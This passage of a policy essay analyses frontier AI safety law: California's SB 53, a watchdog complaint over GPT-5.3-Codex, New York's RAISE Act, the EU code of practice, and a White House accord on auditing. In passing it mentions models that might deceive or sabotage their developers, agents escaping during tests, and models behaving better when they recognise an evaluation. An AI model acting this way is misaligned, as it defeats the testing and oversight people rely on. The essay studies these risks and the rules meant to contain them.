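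Its main duties fall on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Such a company must publish and follow a framework explaining, among other things, how it sets danger thresholds, tests for them, chooses safeguards and protects its model weights. It may change the framework, but must publish any important change within 30 days, with its reasons. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risk. Roughly speaking, the law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

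The law also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Large developers may not mislead people about whether they are following their frameworks. A statement made in good faith is exempt if it was reasonable in the circumstances. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

Suppose a company writes in its framework that outside experts will test every model for help with biological weapons, then releases a model without those tests. Before SB 53, a critic could call this a broken promise, and the company could reply that its policy was voluntary. Under SB 53, skipping the tests breaks the law, and announcing that it followed its framework would probably be a second violation.

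But the company could have written that it would test a model "where appropriate", and the state would then have to show that testing was appropriate. If the company had never mentioned outside experts, releasing the model without them would not be a violation.

A million dollars is also little money for these companies. Anthropic had revenue of $35 billion in the year to September 2026, according to Mowshowitz, so it took in a million dollars about every 15 minutes. Its managers are likely to worry more about a public lawsuit, with investigators reading internal messages about safety, than about the fine.

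### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first prominent allegation under SB 53 in February 2026. OpenAI had released a programming model called GPT-5.3-Codex and classified it as "high" risk for cybersecurity. The group said OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards to stop such a model from deceiving its makers or sabotaging their work, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

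OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the company had meant to require those safeguards only for a model that could also act on its own over long periods. It said its tests and internal experts suggested that this model couldn't, and that it was confident it had complied with SB 53.

According to Fortune (2026), the Midas Project answered that OpenAI should have clarified an unclear rule before the release. That seems right, because OpenAI wrote the rule, knew which model it was about to release, and could have published a correction with its reasons. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against whoever drafted it, and if they treated safety frameworks the same way, OpenAI's defence would be weak. But nobody yet knows whether they will. OpenAI may also have intended its reading all along, in which case it worded the rule badly but didn't ignore it.

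The attorney general's office told Fortune it was committed to enforcing state law but did not say whether it would investigate. No penalty over GPT-5.3-Codex has become public. California's November suit is about agents escaping during tests rather than this release, and its two reported claims, unfair competition and public nuisance, rest on much older laws.

### New York and the European code

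New York's RAISE Act shows how a law that limits risk can become one that requires paperwork. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have forbidden a developer to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A court could have applied that standard much as it applies reasonable care to drivers. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after negotiating changes that removed the ban and brought the act close to SB 53.

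The European Union kept a requirement about the risk itself. Under its AI Act, companies with the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as a model helping people make weapons or escaping human control. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign but is still bound by the act.

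| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the safety framework? | The company | The company | The company, following the code if it signed |
| Can the state reject the company's view that a risk is acceptable? | No, unless the company misled people or broke its framework | Largely no | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | Depends on the harm, from 2 days |
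| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| In force | January 2026 | Due in January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |

Companies that sign the European code still decide how much risk they would accept. But they must justify that level to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. In most cases they must also bring in independent evaluators. The Commission can demand information, test a model itself and order a company to reduce the risk. The largest fine for a company with revenue of $35 billion would be just over $1 billion, about a thousand times California's maximum for one violation.

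### Does the law reward companies for promising less?

If a company can only break the rules it writes, its lawyers have a reason to keep the rules few and vague. Imagine a company that adds an ambitious promise to its framework and expects to keep it in 95% of releases. With 20 releases over the next five years, the chance that it will break the promise at least once is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%.

A rival that makes no such promise avoids this legal risk, even if it never does the work. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, said SB 53 requires a company to "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and communicate honestly about it. He was criticizing OpenAI for failing to meet such a low standard, but his description also explains why a cautious company might promise even less.

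Securities law also gives companies a reason to keep their safety claims vague. Dorsey & Whitney points out that by contrasting Cigna's generic statements with Jinkosolar's specific ones, the judges effectively gave companies guidance on how to describe their compliance. A company takes little legal risk by saying "we take safety seriously, in a complex and changing field," but if it says how many people monitor its agents at night, a future plaintiff can check that claim.

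Companies can also keep their ambitions and their legal duties in separate documents. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with SB 53, and describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. If only the compliance framework counts as its framework under the law, breaking the scaling policy would not automatically be illegal. Anthropic could fairly say that this lets it try out stricter rules without a fine for each mistake. But Californians who read the better-known scaling policy may assume that the state can enforce it. The state does have some power over it, because the ban on misleading statements forbids Anthropic to misrepresent how it manages catastrophic risk in either document.

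Companies also have reasons to promise more. Customers, recruits and the AI Office may want definite commitments, and California requires a company that weakens its framework to explain why publicly. Legislators could strengthen these reasons by setting a minimum, such as outside tests before release, and penalizing any company that falls short of it, even if the company had promised less.

### What the White House Accord adds

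On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces the accord's opening claim that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Here "responsible" refers to a duty rather than praise, and the duty falls on each company separately, with no mention of the government's share.

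The signatories agreed to four layers of oversight:

1. Controls that monitor models during training and use, including for hacking and for help with biological or chemical weapons.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

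Like the companies' 2023 commitments to the White House, the accord carries no penalty. When reporters asked Trump whether it was binding, he said it was "morally" binding, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). He also called it "self-policing", according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

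The accord had no dates until December. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the six companies have now agreed to form their internal teams, hire outside auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31, 2026. They are to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place by January 31, 2027, and to "aim" to hold a board committee meeting by the same day. The accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish.

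The dates make the accord easier to enforce indirectly. The FTC can act against a company that deceives consumers about a fact that matters to them, and "we hired an independent auditor in December" is a claim of fact rather than puffery like "we are committed to safety." The agency's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is a vice chair of the task force that agreed on the dates with the companies, so he should know what they promised.

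### What can an auditor check?

Under the accord, an auditor assesses whether controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended". The company decides how they are intended to operate. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common auditor or testing method. A financial auditor, by contrast, checks a company's accounts against accounting standards that the company didn't write.

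Suppose a company intends its filter to block at least 95% of requests for help with weapons. The auditor sends 1,000 test requests, and the filter blocks 960, so it is operating as intended. At that rate, about 400 of every 10,000 real requests a year would get through. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm one answer could do, which the auditor hasn't examined.

| What an auditor might examine | A possible finding | Does the accord call for it? |
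|---|---|---|
| Procedure | The company ran every test on its list | Yes, as part of checking the controls |
| Operation | The filter blocks what the company means it to block | Yes |
| Design | A patient expert could get round the filter even when it works | Not clearly |
| Risk judgement | The remaining danger is too great to release the model | No |

Very reliable controls are harder to audit. To be 95% confident that a filter fails less than once in 10,000 attempts, an auditor would need about 30,000 varied tests with no failures. Even that result would apply only to attacks like those tested. If a model behaves better when it recognises an evaluation, as Anthropic warned investors it might, more tests of the same kind won't help much.

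Even without measuring the risk itself, an auditor could still examine how a company judged it. Financial auditors already do this with loans that customers may never repay. They test the assumptions behind the company's estimate and compare last year's estimate with what happened. An auditor of an AI company could compare how many successful attacks on its filters the company had predicted with how many it found. The auditor could also ask whether managers left out bad test results, and speak to staff who opposed a release.

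The company chooses and pays its auditor, and the accord requires only that the findings go to the board committee. A company might pick a lenient auditor or keep an unfavourable report to itself. But even a private report would change the company's legal position, because once the board has read that the monitoring doesn't work, the company can no longer tell Californians in good faith that it does.
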